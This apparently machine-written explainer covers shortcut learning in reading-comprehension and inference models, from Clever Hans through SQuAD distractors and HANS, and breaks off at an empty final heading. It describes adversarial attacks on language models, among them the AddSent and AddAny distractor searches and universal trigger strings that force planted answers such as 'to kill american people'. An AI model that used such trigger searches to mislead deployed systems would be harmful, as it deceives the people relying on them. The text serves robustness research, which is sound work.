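# Distractor sentences and word-overlap shortcuts in machine reading, and whether large language models outgrew them

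## What is a shortcut, and why test for one?

Machine reading is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with programs that answer questions about the meaning of a text. Researchers compare these programs on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers, and by 2017 the best programs had come close to human scores on some of the largest benchmarks. Several papers then showed that a high score did not guarantee that a program understood the text. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one irrelevant sentence to each test paragraph, and the average score of sixteen programs fell from 75 to 36 out of 100. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found that programs for judging whether one sentence follows from another almost always answered yes when the second sentence reused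 the words of the first.

The usual explanation is that the systems had learned shortcuts. A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers to most of a test's questions but is not the skill the test is meant to measure. One example is picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Jia and Liang's extra sentence is a distractor, which is text that leaves the right answer unchanged but may lead a model to a wrong one.

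### Clever Hans

The standard illustration of a shortcut is Hans, a horse in Berlin whose owner, Mr. von Osten, had taught him for four years. In 1904 Hans tapped out answers to multiplication and division problems with his hoof, and he also seemed to read words and know the calendar. He answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made ordinary trickery hard to believe. In September a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, reported that it had found no tricks. Many people took this to mean that the horse could think, though the commission had not said so.

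The psychologist Carl Stumpf then led a proper investigation in October and November 1904 (many accounts give 1907), and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. According to Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911), they mainly compared how the horse did on the same kind of problem when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. With number cards, Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time when nobody did. For addition, two men each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know both. He got 3 of 31 sums right, then 29 of 31 when the experimenters repeated the sums knowing the result. In tests with large blinders, he was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he certainly could not.

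Pfungst alternated the conditions so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or confused horse. He also found the cue. After asking a question, people unknowingly bent their heads and upper bodies very slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, the questioners jerked their heads very slightly upward, again without knowing it, and he stopped. Pfungst learned to make these movements deliberately and could then get any answer he liked from the horse without asking a question.

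Stumpf's account of how this came about is what matters for machines. Von Osten rewarded the horse with bread and carrots for right answers. He meant to reward arithmetic, but the horse could earn the same food by watching him.

Training a machine learning model is similar, because the procedure adjusts the model towards right answers however it reaches them. Researchers therefore call it "Clever Hans" behaviour when a model gets right answers from an unintended cue. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that recognised photographs of horses partly by a source tag, a small line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures in its dataset. Cutting the tag out sharply weakened the classifier's evidence for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed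 the answer from "car" to "horse". A neural network that also had excellent accuracy on the same dataset relied on the horse and rider, so researchers could not have told from accuracy that the two programs worked differently. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats "Clever Hans" behaviour and shortcuts as the same thing. The comparison is loose in one respect, since Hans took his cues from a live person, while a text model has to find them in the test items.

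### Two reading tasks

Most of the evidence on shortcuts in reading comes from two tasks. In one, a program reads a paragraph and answers a question about it. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), contains 107,785 such questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote the questions and highlighted each answer in the paragraph, so every answer is a span, a run of words copied from the text. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation is condensed water vapour that falls under gravity, and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

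Programs often return a span that is slightly too long or too short, so SQuAD's main measure gives partial credit. It is the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the program's words that belong to the correct answer) with recall $R$ (the share of the correct answer's words that the program returned):

$$F_1 = 100 \cdot \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the correct answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the program returns "monsoon trough". Articles and punctuation are ignored, so the correct answer has four words. Both returned words are among them, so $P = 1$, $R = 2/4$, and the F1 score is 67. When several people have answered the same question, the program gets the score for its best match, and the final score is the average over all questions. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored human answers against one another, people got 86.8 on the test questions, losing points mostly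 because they disagreed about inessential words. By the time of Jia and Liang's paper, the best system had reached 84.7, and the human score reported at the time was 91.2.

The other task is natural language inference, or NLI. The program gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to choose one of three labels. *Entailment* means the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, *contradiction* means it must be false, and *neutral* means it could be either. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, a dataset of 433,000 such pairs. One pair has the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The label is neutral, because the premise gives no reason for the diet. For the same premise, "I do not eat meat" would be an entailment,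 and "I eat steak every day" would be a contradiction.

For each premise in MNLI, a crowdworker wrote one hypothesis that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The three labels are therefore about equally common, and blind guessing scores about 33%. Other workers then checked the test pairs. One of the four who checked the lacto-vegetarian pair chose entailment, and across the dataset an individual label agreed with the majority label 88.7% of the time, so even a perfect reader would not score 100%.

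### Why an ordinary test misses a shortcut

The usual way to test a model is to split a dataset at random, train on one part and test on the part held out. This catches a model that has only stored its training answers, but it cannot catch a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules a model could learn by where they work. Some work only on the training items. Others also work on new items that come from the same source in the same way, as the held-out items do. A shortcut is a rule of this second kind that fails when the items change in ways that should not matter, whereas the rule the designers intended keeps working.

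Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example using pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network trained to tell them apart did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy dropped to random guessing, because it had learned positions. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original layout, since the moons are smaller. Rules based on position, pixel count and shape all get the same score as long as the test pictures resemble the training pictures, and nothing in the training data indicates that people intended the network to use shape.

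In a text dataset, too, a rule that answers 90% of items correctly will score about 90% on a random held-out part, and so will a careful reader who slips on one item in ten. Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly assigned whole articles to training and test sets to keep test paragraphs out of training. But the same kind of worker wrote the questions in both sets, using the same web form, so both sets contain whatever habits those workers had.

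To expose a shortcut, a test has to change the particular thing that the shortcut depends on, and unfamiliar subject matter alone may not do that. MNLI has premises from ten genres, such as travel guides and telephone calls, but its training set covers only five of them. ESIM, a standard model of the time, scored 72.3% on the familiar genres and 72.1% on the new ones. These similar scores don't rule out a shortcut, because workers wrote the hypotheses for every genre under nearly the same instructions, and a rule that exploited their habits would have worked on the new genres too. ESIM was also one of the models that later failed McCoy and colleagues' test almost completely.

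Doing that requires a guess about what the shortcut is. McCoy and colleagues guessed that NLI models label a pair "entailment" whenever all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. This rule gives the right label for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". If the two nouns in the premise are swapped, the rule still gives "entailment", which is now wrong. Any model that uses the rule will fail a test with many pairs of this second kind. Pairs of the first kind serve the same purpose as Pfungst's alternating trials, since they show whether the model can handle such sentences when the cue leads to the right answer.

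Failures also need checking, because a badly made test can cause them. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which likens language models' answers on psychological tests to Hans's tapping, cites a critique by Lawsen (2025) of tests that used logic puzzles. Some of the models' apparent failures came from limits on output length, and some of the puzzles had no solution. For distractor tests, the natural safeguard is to check whether people still answer the altered items correctly.

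### Three generations of model

The systems that Jia and Liang tested in 2017 learned to answer questions mainly from SQuAD's own training questions. From 2018, researchers increasingly started with a pretrained model such as Google's BERT, which had already learned a good deal about language by predicting missing words in a large body of text. They then fine-tuned it, or trained it further on examples of one task. McCoy and colleagues tested a BERT model that had been fine-tuned on MNLI.

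Today people mostly prompt large language models, describing the task in words and adding few or no examples. In one experiment in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) gave such models two sentences and told them to answer with one word ("entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction"). Some recent models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

A model fine-tuned on MNLI can learn shortcuts directly from the crowdworkers' habits in its training pairs. A prompted model has had no separate training on the task, so it is less likely to share those habits. But its pretraining text comes from a large part of the web, where the benchmarks, including the trap sets, are published. Its training data may therefore contain test items, which researchers call contamination.

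### What a pass could mean

Suppose, then, that a current model gets the old trap items right. It may have learned to read well enough that the traps no longer work. It may have learned the published test, from the items themselves or from discussions of them. Or it may have dropped the old shortcut for another one that happens to work on these items too. Whether large models outgrew the traps depends on which of these is true, and a score on the published items cannot decide it. Fresh items, written after the model's training data were collected, can help:

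| What the model learned | Published items | Fresh items with the familiar cues | Fresh items where the cues are absent or mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| To read | High score | High score | High score |
| The published test | High score | Low score | Low score |
| Another shortcut | High score | High score | Low score |

The middle row has some precedent. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites Zhang and colleagues (2024), who found that models scored higher on public mathematics benchmarks than on equivalent private problems. The gap tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate training examples.

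Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new NLI pairs to separate memory from shortcuts, using premises from Wikipedia pages that appeared after 1 September 2026. Some of the hypotheses follow MNLI's style, while others avoid its best-known cues, such as the word "not" in contradictions. They also deleted whole classes of words from the items. If models succeed through memory, they should do best on damaged items they were trained on, but if they succeed through shortcuts, they should do best on items whose cue words survive, whether or not those items were in the training data.

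Real scores will usually fall between the cases in the table, because a model can read some items and guess others from a cue. Fresh items may also resemble the old ones so closely that a model can work out the answer from similar questions in its training data, without the general skill. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls this approximate retrieval. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell lists it alongside contamination and shortcuts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the write-up of her 2025 keynote at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. New kinds of distractor are a better check for approximate retrieval than new examples of an old kind.

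Mitchell uses Clever Hans to argue that AI researchers should borrow the habits of animal psychology: control experiments for rival explanations, varied test items, and curiosity about how the subject produces its answers. Geirhos and colleagues go a little further and recommend crediting a model with a high-level ability only when no shortcut would explain its results equally well. This standard is demanding, and no model could meet it if "some shortcut that nobody has thought of" counted as an explanation. Pfungst identified a specific cue, the head movement, and then used it to make the horse give whatever answer he chose. Similarly, a claim that a current model relies on a shortcut is strongest when someone can say which words carry the cue, change them, and predict how the answer will change.

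## How did one added sentence defeat reading systems?

Jia and Liang suspected that many SQuAD systems were finding words from the question in the paragraph and returning a nearby phrase of the right type, such as a person's name for a "who" question. Such a system should be misled by a sentence that resembles the question but is about something else. In one test paragraph, quarterback John Elway leads the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, a system called BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway". After Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph, BiDAF answered "Jeff Dean".

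### The rules of the test

Jia and Liang call a procedure that alters test items an adversary. An adversary $A$ takes a paragraph $p$, a question $q$ and the correct answer $a$, sometimes with access to the model $f$ as well, and returns an altered item. The model's adversarial accuracy is its average score on the altered items:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f),\, f\big)$$

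Here $D$ is the set of test items and $v$ is the F1 score of the model's answer on one item. Without $A$, the formula gives ordinary accuracy.

The number means little unless the altered items are fair. Jia and Liang therefore require that an altered item stay close to the original and that a human reader still judge the listed answer correct. Their own adversaries only add a sentence, so the item is valid as long as that sentence does not contradict the correct answer, a property they call compatible. The Jeff Dean sentence is compatible because it gives a jersey number rather than an age and names a different game.

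They put the sentence at the end of the paragraph, a choice they describe as somewhat arbitrary. Putting it in the middle might have separated a pronoun from its noun, and putting it at the beginning would have placed it where readers expect to find the paragraph's topic.

### How AddSent writes a distractor

The main adversary, AddSent, turns the question into a misleading statement. Jia and Liang illustrate its four steps with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

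1. A program changes the question's meaning. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from a dictionary database, and it replaces names and numbers with the nearest word in GloVe, a collection of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. The program picks a fake answer. It sorts the correct answer into one of 26 types, each of which has a fake answer that the researchers chose in advance. In this case the fake answer is "Central Park".
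3. About 50 handwritten grammar rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence's grammar, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or incompatible.

This leaves up to five usable sentences per question. AddSent tries them all on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If the first step finds no word to change, or the crowdworkers reject every version, AddSent returns the original item, so the averages below include some items with no distractor.

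AddOneSent, a simpler variant, adds one of the approved sentences at random. It doesn't query the model, so every model is tested on the same sentence.

### Searching for nonsense

The third adversary, AddAny, does not need to produce a grammatical sentence. It starts with ten random common English words and goes through the positions in random order. At each position, it tries 20 other common words and every word in the question, then keeps the word that gives the lowest expected F1 score, calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to different answers. The search makes up to six passes and stops as soon as the model's answer scores zero. If three passes fail, it adds four new random starting points and searches from all of them in parallel.

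Jia (2020), in *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems*, gives an example of a search for five words that change a model's answer when added to a paragraph. The paragraph is about Nikola Tesla's youth, and the question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" The search begins with "spring attention income getting reached" and ends with "tesla move move other george", which changes the model's answer from "Prague" to "george".

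AddAny needs far more access to a model than AddSent does, because it may query the model thousands of times for one question and has to see the model's output probabilities. AddCommon runs the same search using only the list of common words. Jia and Liang included it to test whether they could distract a model without copying the question's words.

### The scores

The slow searches limited the test to 1,000 randomly chosen SQuAD questions. Jia and Liang developed their methods on two designs, Match-LSTM and BiDAF, each in a single version and an ensemble version, which combines several trained copies. They then ran AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve more published systems that they had not used during development. These are the F1 scores:

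| Reader | Original | AddSent | AddOneSent | AddAny | AddCommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 27.3 | 39.0 | 7.6 | 38.9 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 29.4 | 41.8 | 11.7 | 51.0 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 | 4.8 | 41.7 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 46.9 | 2.7 | 52.6 |
| Average of all sixteen systems | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 | – | – |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 | – | – |

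AddAny lowered the average score of the first four systems to 6.7. AddSent also lowered the scores of the twelve other systems, each by at least 27 points. The researchers had not tuned anything on those twelve, so the weakness was not limited to two designs.

A system's original score was also a poor predictor of its score under AddSent. The SEDT ensemble fell from 80.1 to 35.0, while DCR, which had the second-lowest original score (69.3), fell only to 37.8. The two versions of Mnemonic Reader did best, at about 46. Jia and Liang guessed that a component linking distant parts of the paragraph helped Mnemonic Reader gather evidence for the correct answer, but they did not test this. Later systems scored higher, though in Jia's thesis BERT is still more than 18 points behind people on these items.

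### Why the second human score is the fairer one

People lost 13.1 points under AddSent, mostly because of how it picks its sentence rather than because the sentences confused them. For each version of an item, Jia and Liang asked three crowdworkers to copy the answer from the paragraph and took the majority answer. AddSent then counted the worst result among up to five versions.

People make occasional mistakes whatever the paragraph contains, and taking the worst of five results makes those mistakes more likely to lower the score. Suppose a group of three gets 5% of questions wrong through carelessness alone. If five such groups answer the same question, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. Human accuracy would appear to fall sharply even if the added sentences had no effect.

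AddOneSent adds one random sentence per question, so each question gives a reader one chance to be misled. People lost only 3.4 points on it, while the sixteen systems lost about 29 on average. The test is also fairer to the systems because it does not search for the sentence that hurts each one most.

The wrong answers also support this conclusion. Jia and Liang examined questions that a model or person answered correctly before the sentence was added and incorrectly afterward. The four main models chose words from the added sentence in 96.6% of these failures, compared with 27.3% for people. The other human errors look like ordinary mistakes.

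Jia and Liang read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's AddSent failures to check whether any of the added sentences really did answer the question. They found one that did, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic" and so had barely changed the meaning. Seven other sentences had small grammatical errors, such as "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters," but none was hard to understand. They found no contradictions in 100 AddAny failures. They could not run AddAny on people because the search needs too many answers from the reader, so there are human scores only for the grammatical distractors.

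### What the models were matching

If the systems were matching words, they should still answer correctly when the true passage matches the question better than the distractor does. Jia and Liang found roughly this pattern. Among questions that the BiDAF ensemble still got right under AddSent, 41.5% shared an exact run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong.

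The ensemble was also less likely to fail on short questions. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of its successes and 11.8% of its failures. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question, which can remove most of the resemblance between a short question and the added sentence, but a long question still shares many words with it. In some failures, a few added words were enough. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption".

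In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) estimated how much each word of a question contributed to the answer given by a newer SQuAD system with an F1 score of 84.6. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in small steps from an empty question to the real one and adds up each word's effect on the model's confidence along the way. They applied it to 1,000 AddSent items whose questions the system had originally answered correctly. With the added sentence, the system got 508 of them wrong.

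Mudrakarta and colleagues predicted that a distractor would tend to fail if it left out a noun or adjective that the model relied on. Of the distractors that did, 63% failed, compared with 40% of the others. For the question "Who was Count of Melfi", the sentence "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" had no effect, but "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Melfi" changed the answer. In several other examples where they restored a missing word, they also moved the sentence to the front of the paragraph, so the word may not fully explain the changed answers. Word matching explains a good part of the behaviour, but not all of it, since many distractors that kept the important words also failed.

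### Overstability

Jia and Liang call the weakness overstability, which means that a model treats sentences with different meanings as if they were the same. In the Tesla example, AddSent produces "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." The sentence is about another man and another year, yet when asked where Tesla moved in 1880, the model answers "Chicago."

The better-known adversarial examples come from image recognition and rely on the opposite weakness. Researchers add noise to a picture, too faint for people to notice, and the classifier changes its label. The classifier is oversensitive, since it treats two pictures of the same thing as different. The closest equivalent for text would be a paraphrase, which changes the words and keeps the meaning. But good paraphrases were hard to generate automatically, because most edits to a sentence alter its meaning. Jia and Liang made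 use of this by altering the meaning on purpose and checking whether the model detected the change. Teaching a model to ignore small changes is a sensible defense against image noise, but a reading system has to detect when one changed name makes a sentence irrelevant.

Jia later traced part of the problem to SQuAD's design. Every question has its answer in the paragraph, so a model can pick the span that seems most closely related to the question without deciding whether it really answers it. This is usually enough because most paragraphs contain few plausible candidates, and AddSent works by adding another.

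This account explains the nonsense strings less well. "Tesla move move other george" has hardly any meaning, rather than a different meaning from the true sentence. AddCommon also cut the average score of the four main systems to 46.1 without deliberately using the question's words, so the systems must have had weaknesses besides relying on word overlap.

### Did the same sentences fool other models?

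A distractor that fools only the model it was built for might reflect a quirk of that model's training. Jia and Liang therefore tested each of their four main models on the distractor sentences that worked best against each of the other three.

AddSent sentences chosen to fool one model also worked well against others. The four systems scored between 31.6 and 40.3 on sentences chosen against another model, not far above their scores on sentences chosen against themselves. The transferred sentences were also harder than random ones. The single Match-LSTM scored 39.0 under AddOneSent, which uses a random sentence, but about 32 on sentences chosen against one of the other models.

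The AddAny strings transferred less well, except between closely related models. Strings that brought the single Match-LSTM down to 7.6 left the BiDAF ensemble at 60.9, while strings built against the BiDAF ensemble brought the single BiDAF down to 25.0. Much of AddAny's effect thus came from fitting the string to one model. The scores of 36.4 and 46.6 are therefore more informative about how these systems read than the 6.7.

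### One string for every paragraph

AddSent and AddAny generate a new distractor for each question. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a single string that would mislead a model on every paragraph. They chose a false answer for each of four question types, such as "new york" for "where" questions, and searched for words to put around it. The search used BiDAF's gradients to estimate how replacing each word would change the probability of the false answer, and repeatedly swapped in words expected to raise it.

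Wallace and colleagues added a string of words to the front of every paragraph, using a different string for each type of question, to make the model return a planted answer. A shortened form of the string for "why" questions is "why how because to kill american people". In a paragraph where Tesla walks for exercise, it changes the model's answer to "Why did he walk?" from "exercise" to "to kill american people". The strings made the model return exactly the planted answer on 31.6% of "why" questions, 48.3% of "who" questions, 44.0% of "when" questions and 46.7% of "where" questions. Adding the planted answer alone did substantially worse, so the surrounding words mattered.

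The strings also worked, though unevenly, on three systems that the search had not used. On a BiDAF variant that used ELMo word representations, the original "why" string succeeded 49.7% of the time and the "who" string 4.2%. The shortened "why" string reached 72.9% on that variant, but the researchers had chosen which words to cut by querying the same model.

To find out what the strings exploited, Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?" BiDAF then returned the planted answer every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96.0% of the time for "why". They concluded that the model was strongly biased towards the planted phrase because it looked like the right type of answer. Any person's name would answer a bare "who?", yet BiDAF always returned the planted name rather than another from the paragraph. With full questions,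 the "who" string failed about half the time, so the rest of the question must have helped to keep the model on the original text.

Wallace and colleagues also couldn't explain the effect by suggestive words alone. "Because" is the word most strongly associated with answers to "why" questions in SQuAD, and it appeared in the "why" string. But when they built strings only from words that often appear near answers of each type, the best ones did little better than the planted answer alone. Word order mattered too, since most reshuffled strings did poorly.

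### Questions meant to need two documents

One possible remedy was to ask questions that no single sentence could answer. HotpotQA, a 2018 dataset of 113,000 questions, was an attempt at this. Crowdworkers wrote each question to require facts from two Wikipedia articles, and in the standard test the system reads the opening paragraphs of those two articles along with eight other paragraphs. One question is what the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel was voted in 1992 by the IFFHS, a football statistics body. The system is meant to learn from one paragraph that the father is Peter Schmeichel, and from another that Peter was voted World's Best Goalkeeper.

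Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, noticed that a system could skip the first step and find the answer by matching "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992", because none of the other documents mentioned a 1992 IFFHS vote about anyone else. They checked 50 questions of this type, in which an entity links the two documents, and found a similar shortcut in 26.

Their adversary, AddDoc, adds whole documents instead of a sentence. It copies the document that contains the answer, changes the answer ("World's Best Goalkeeper" becomes "World's Best Defender") and replaces the linking name with an unrelated title. A model using the shortcut can then find an answer in the copy, even though the copy has no connection to Kasper Schmeichel's father. Since a model might learn to ignore titles that appear nowhere else, AddDoc also adds a real document that mentions the new title. Each added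 document replaces an irrelevant one, so the total length stays about the same.

Adding four fake documents for each document containing the answer cut a strong system's share of exactly correct answers from 42.32% to 26.67%. In 96.3% of the new failures, the system's answer included text from an added document, almost the same proportion that Jia and Liang had found with single sentences. Jiang and Bansal read 50 altered items and found no fake answer that contradicted the real one. The overall drop slightly understates the effect, because about a fifth of the questions ask for a comparison of two things, and AddDoc leaves those unchanged.

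The same system did better when it was also trained to identify the sentences that supported its answer. Its score on the ordinary test barely moved, from 42.32% to 43.12%, but its score with the fake documents rose from 26.67% to 34.00%.

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a BERT system for the same dataset. It read each paragraph separately, so it could not combine facts from two of them. It still scored 67.08 F1, when the best systems on the public leaderboard were just under 70. Its score fell to 46.84 when they replaced the irrelevant paragraphs with ones especially likely to mislead it.

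Min and colleagues also tested whether people could use the shortcut. Graduate students in language processing answered 200 of the linked questions with one of the two necessary paragraphs missing. They scored 82.06, compared with 87.37 for another group that saw all the paragraphs. The researchers then sorted 100 such questions by hand and judged that only 27 required both paragraphs. In another 35, the irrelevant paragraphs offered no plausible competing answer. To answer one of these, a reader had to name the government position held by the woman who played a certain film role, and only one actress in the ten paragraphs had held such a position. A careful person would reasonably find the answer the same way, so using a shortcut does not by itself prove bad reading. The AddSent results are stronger evidence of bad reading because the systems kept following the cue when the paragraph contained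 a sentence that most people could see was about something else.

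## How did shared words fool inference models?

Adding a distractor sentence is a less convenient way to test models in natural language inference than in question answering. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the extra sentence can change how the premise and hypothesis relate, so that the original label no longer holds. Another way to test whether a model relies on matching words is to write new pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but does not follow from it.

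McCoy and Linzen (2018), in *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, tried this with 88 pairs built around the verbs "heard", "believed", "felt" and "claimed". One pairs the premise "The Knights believed the story was awful" with the hypothesis "The Knights believed the story". They assembled the premises from pieces of MNLI's training sentences, so the models had already seen the words and grammatical relations. Five neural networks that scored between 61% and 75% on MNLI got between 3% and 24% of these pairs right. Most of the right answers were on premises with a negation word, such as "They heard the tapes are of no importance". When McCoy and Linzen removed the negation words, no model scored above 3%. The models had apparently reached their right answers by another shortcut, treating a negation in the premise as evidence against entailment.

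McCoy and colleagues then extended the idea to 30,000 pairs in a dataset called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which shares its name with the Berlin horse.

### Three rules, one inside another

HANS tests for three rules. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of its words, whatever their order. Under the subsequence heuristic, it entails any unbroken run of its words. Under the constituent heuristic, it entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, such as a clause. Each rule often gives the right label and sometimes the wrong one:

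| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. | The actor advised the lawyer. | Entailment |
| Lexical overlap | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. | Non-entailment |
| Subsequence | The artist and the student called the judge. | The student called the judge. | Entailment |
| Subsequence | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | Non-entailment |
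| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. | The actor slept. | Entailment |
| Constituent | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. | Non-entailment |

A model that used these rules would answer "entailment" all six times.

Each rule is a special case of the one before it. A complete grammatical unit is always an unbroken run of words, and an unbroken run contains only words from the premise. All three rules apply to "The actor slept" in the last row. "The lawyer danced" is an unbroken run in its premise but not a unit, because "near the lawyer" describes the senator, so only the two broader rules apply. Only the lexical overlap heuristic applies to the swapped sentence about the doctors and the lawyer. McCoy and colleagues put each item under the narrowest rule that covers it, so they can score the three rules separately.

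### Building and scoring the pairs

They wrote ten templates for each heuristic, five where it gives the right label and five where it gives the wrong one. One template pairs the premise "The [noun] near the [other noun] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [other noun] [verb]". They filled each template with different words 1,000 times, which gave 10,000 items per heuristic.

Templates also gave McCoy and colleagues control over the vocabulary. If a premise were "The student read the book" and the hypothesis "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis just because books do not read. They therefore chose nouns and verbs that make sense in either order, so many HANS sentences describe judges, doctors and actors seeing, advising or thanking one another. Verbs such as "believe" needed a different control because they can take a person ("believed the lawyer") or a whole clause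 ("believed the lawyer saw the officer"). Testing a model on a use missing from its training data would be unfair, so they kept only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each relevant use.

HANS has two labels, whereas a model trained on MNLI chooses among three. McCoy and colleagues counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment because the distinction was often unclear for their items. For example, the premise "The actor was helped by the judge" is strictly neutral toward the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge", since the two may have helped each other. But most people would take the premise to suggest that the actor did not help, and MNLI's looser instructions would allow "contradiction". McCoy and colleagues converted the model's highest-scoring label to the two-label scheme after prediction, and merging the labels before training gave similar results.

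Half the items are labeled entailment and half non-entailment, so chance is 50%. A model that guessed at random among its original three labels would score about 67% on the non-entailment items, because two of the three labels count as correct there. A score near zero on those items therefore cannot come from random guessing.

### What the models answered

Three of the four models correspond roughly to the three heuristics. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) treats a sentence as a bag of words and ignores their order. ESIM reads the words in sequence. SPINN combines them according to a grammatical tree that it receives with the sentence. The fourth model was BERT, which was then among the best on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues trained all four on MNLI and got these accuracies, in percent:

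| Model | MNLI test | Entailment items: overlap / subsequence / constituent | Non-entailment items: overlap / subsequence / constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 / 100 / 97 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 / 100 / 99 | 1 / 2 / 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 / 96 / 93 | 2 / 6 / 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 |

Every score is at least 93% where the heuristics give the right label, but where they give the wrong one, nine of the twelve scores are below 10% and none is above 16%. A single average would have hidden this difference. BERT answered "entailment" more than nine times in ten, yet its six scores average about 55%, which looks like guessing.

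The type of model mattered less than one might expect. DA was bound to fail on swapped sentences because it ignores word order, and without word order the premise and hypothesis are identical. ESIM receives word order but did no better. SPINN had the lowest MNLI score. It had the best score on the subsequence items, probably because a string like "the lawyer danced" is not a unit in its parse tree. BERT did worse on subsequence items than on constituent items, even though every constituent is also a subsequence. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the sentences they chose for the subsequence heuristic may be harder.

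BERT's results also varied a lot between templates. It scored 0% on passives and on subject-object swaps, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" with "The artist mentioned the senators". Its best score on the overlap items was 39%, on conjunctions, such as the premise "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" with the hypothesis "The presidents saw the tourists".

Even the 39% overstates how well BERT handled conjunctions. On conjunction items where the hypothesis does follow, it scored 77%, its lowest result on any entailment template. It therefore rejected 23% of the valid conclusions and 39% of the invalid ones, so it could only weakly tell them apart. Its results on conditional clauses are better evidence of reading. It rejected half of the invalid inferences like "The senators ran" from "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", while correctly accepting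 essentially every clause that followed a word like "because". But it wrongly accepted the main clause, concluding from "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" that the lawyer danced.

The size of the failure depends partly on the training run. In *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, three newly trained copies of BERT averaged 9.5% on the non-entailment items for overlap, 1.4% for subsequence and 5.3% for constituent. The overlap score had a standard deviation of almost ten points across the copies. *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) reports a higher average for BERT, 29.3% over all the non-entailment items, and 48.2% for RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining. With differences this large, a small gap between two models on HANS may mean little. All of these averages are still below 50%, while accuracy on the entailment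 items is close to 100%.

### Were the pairs too hard?

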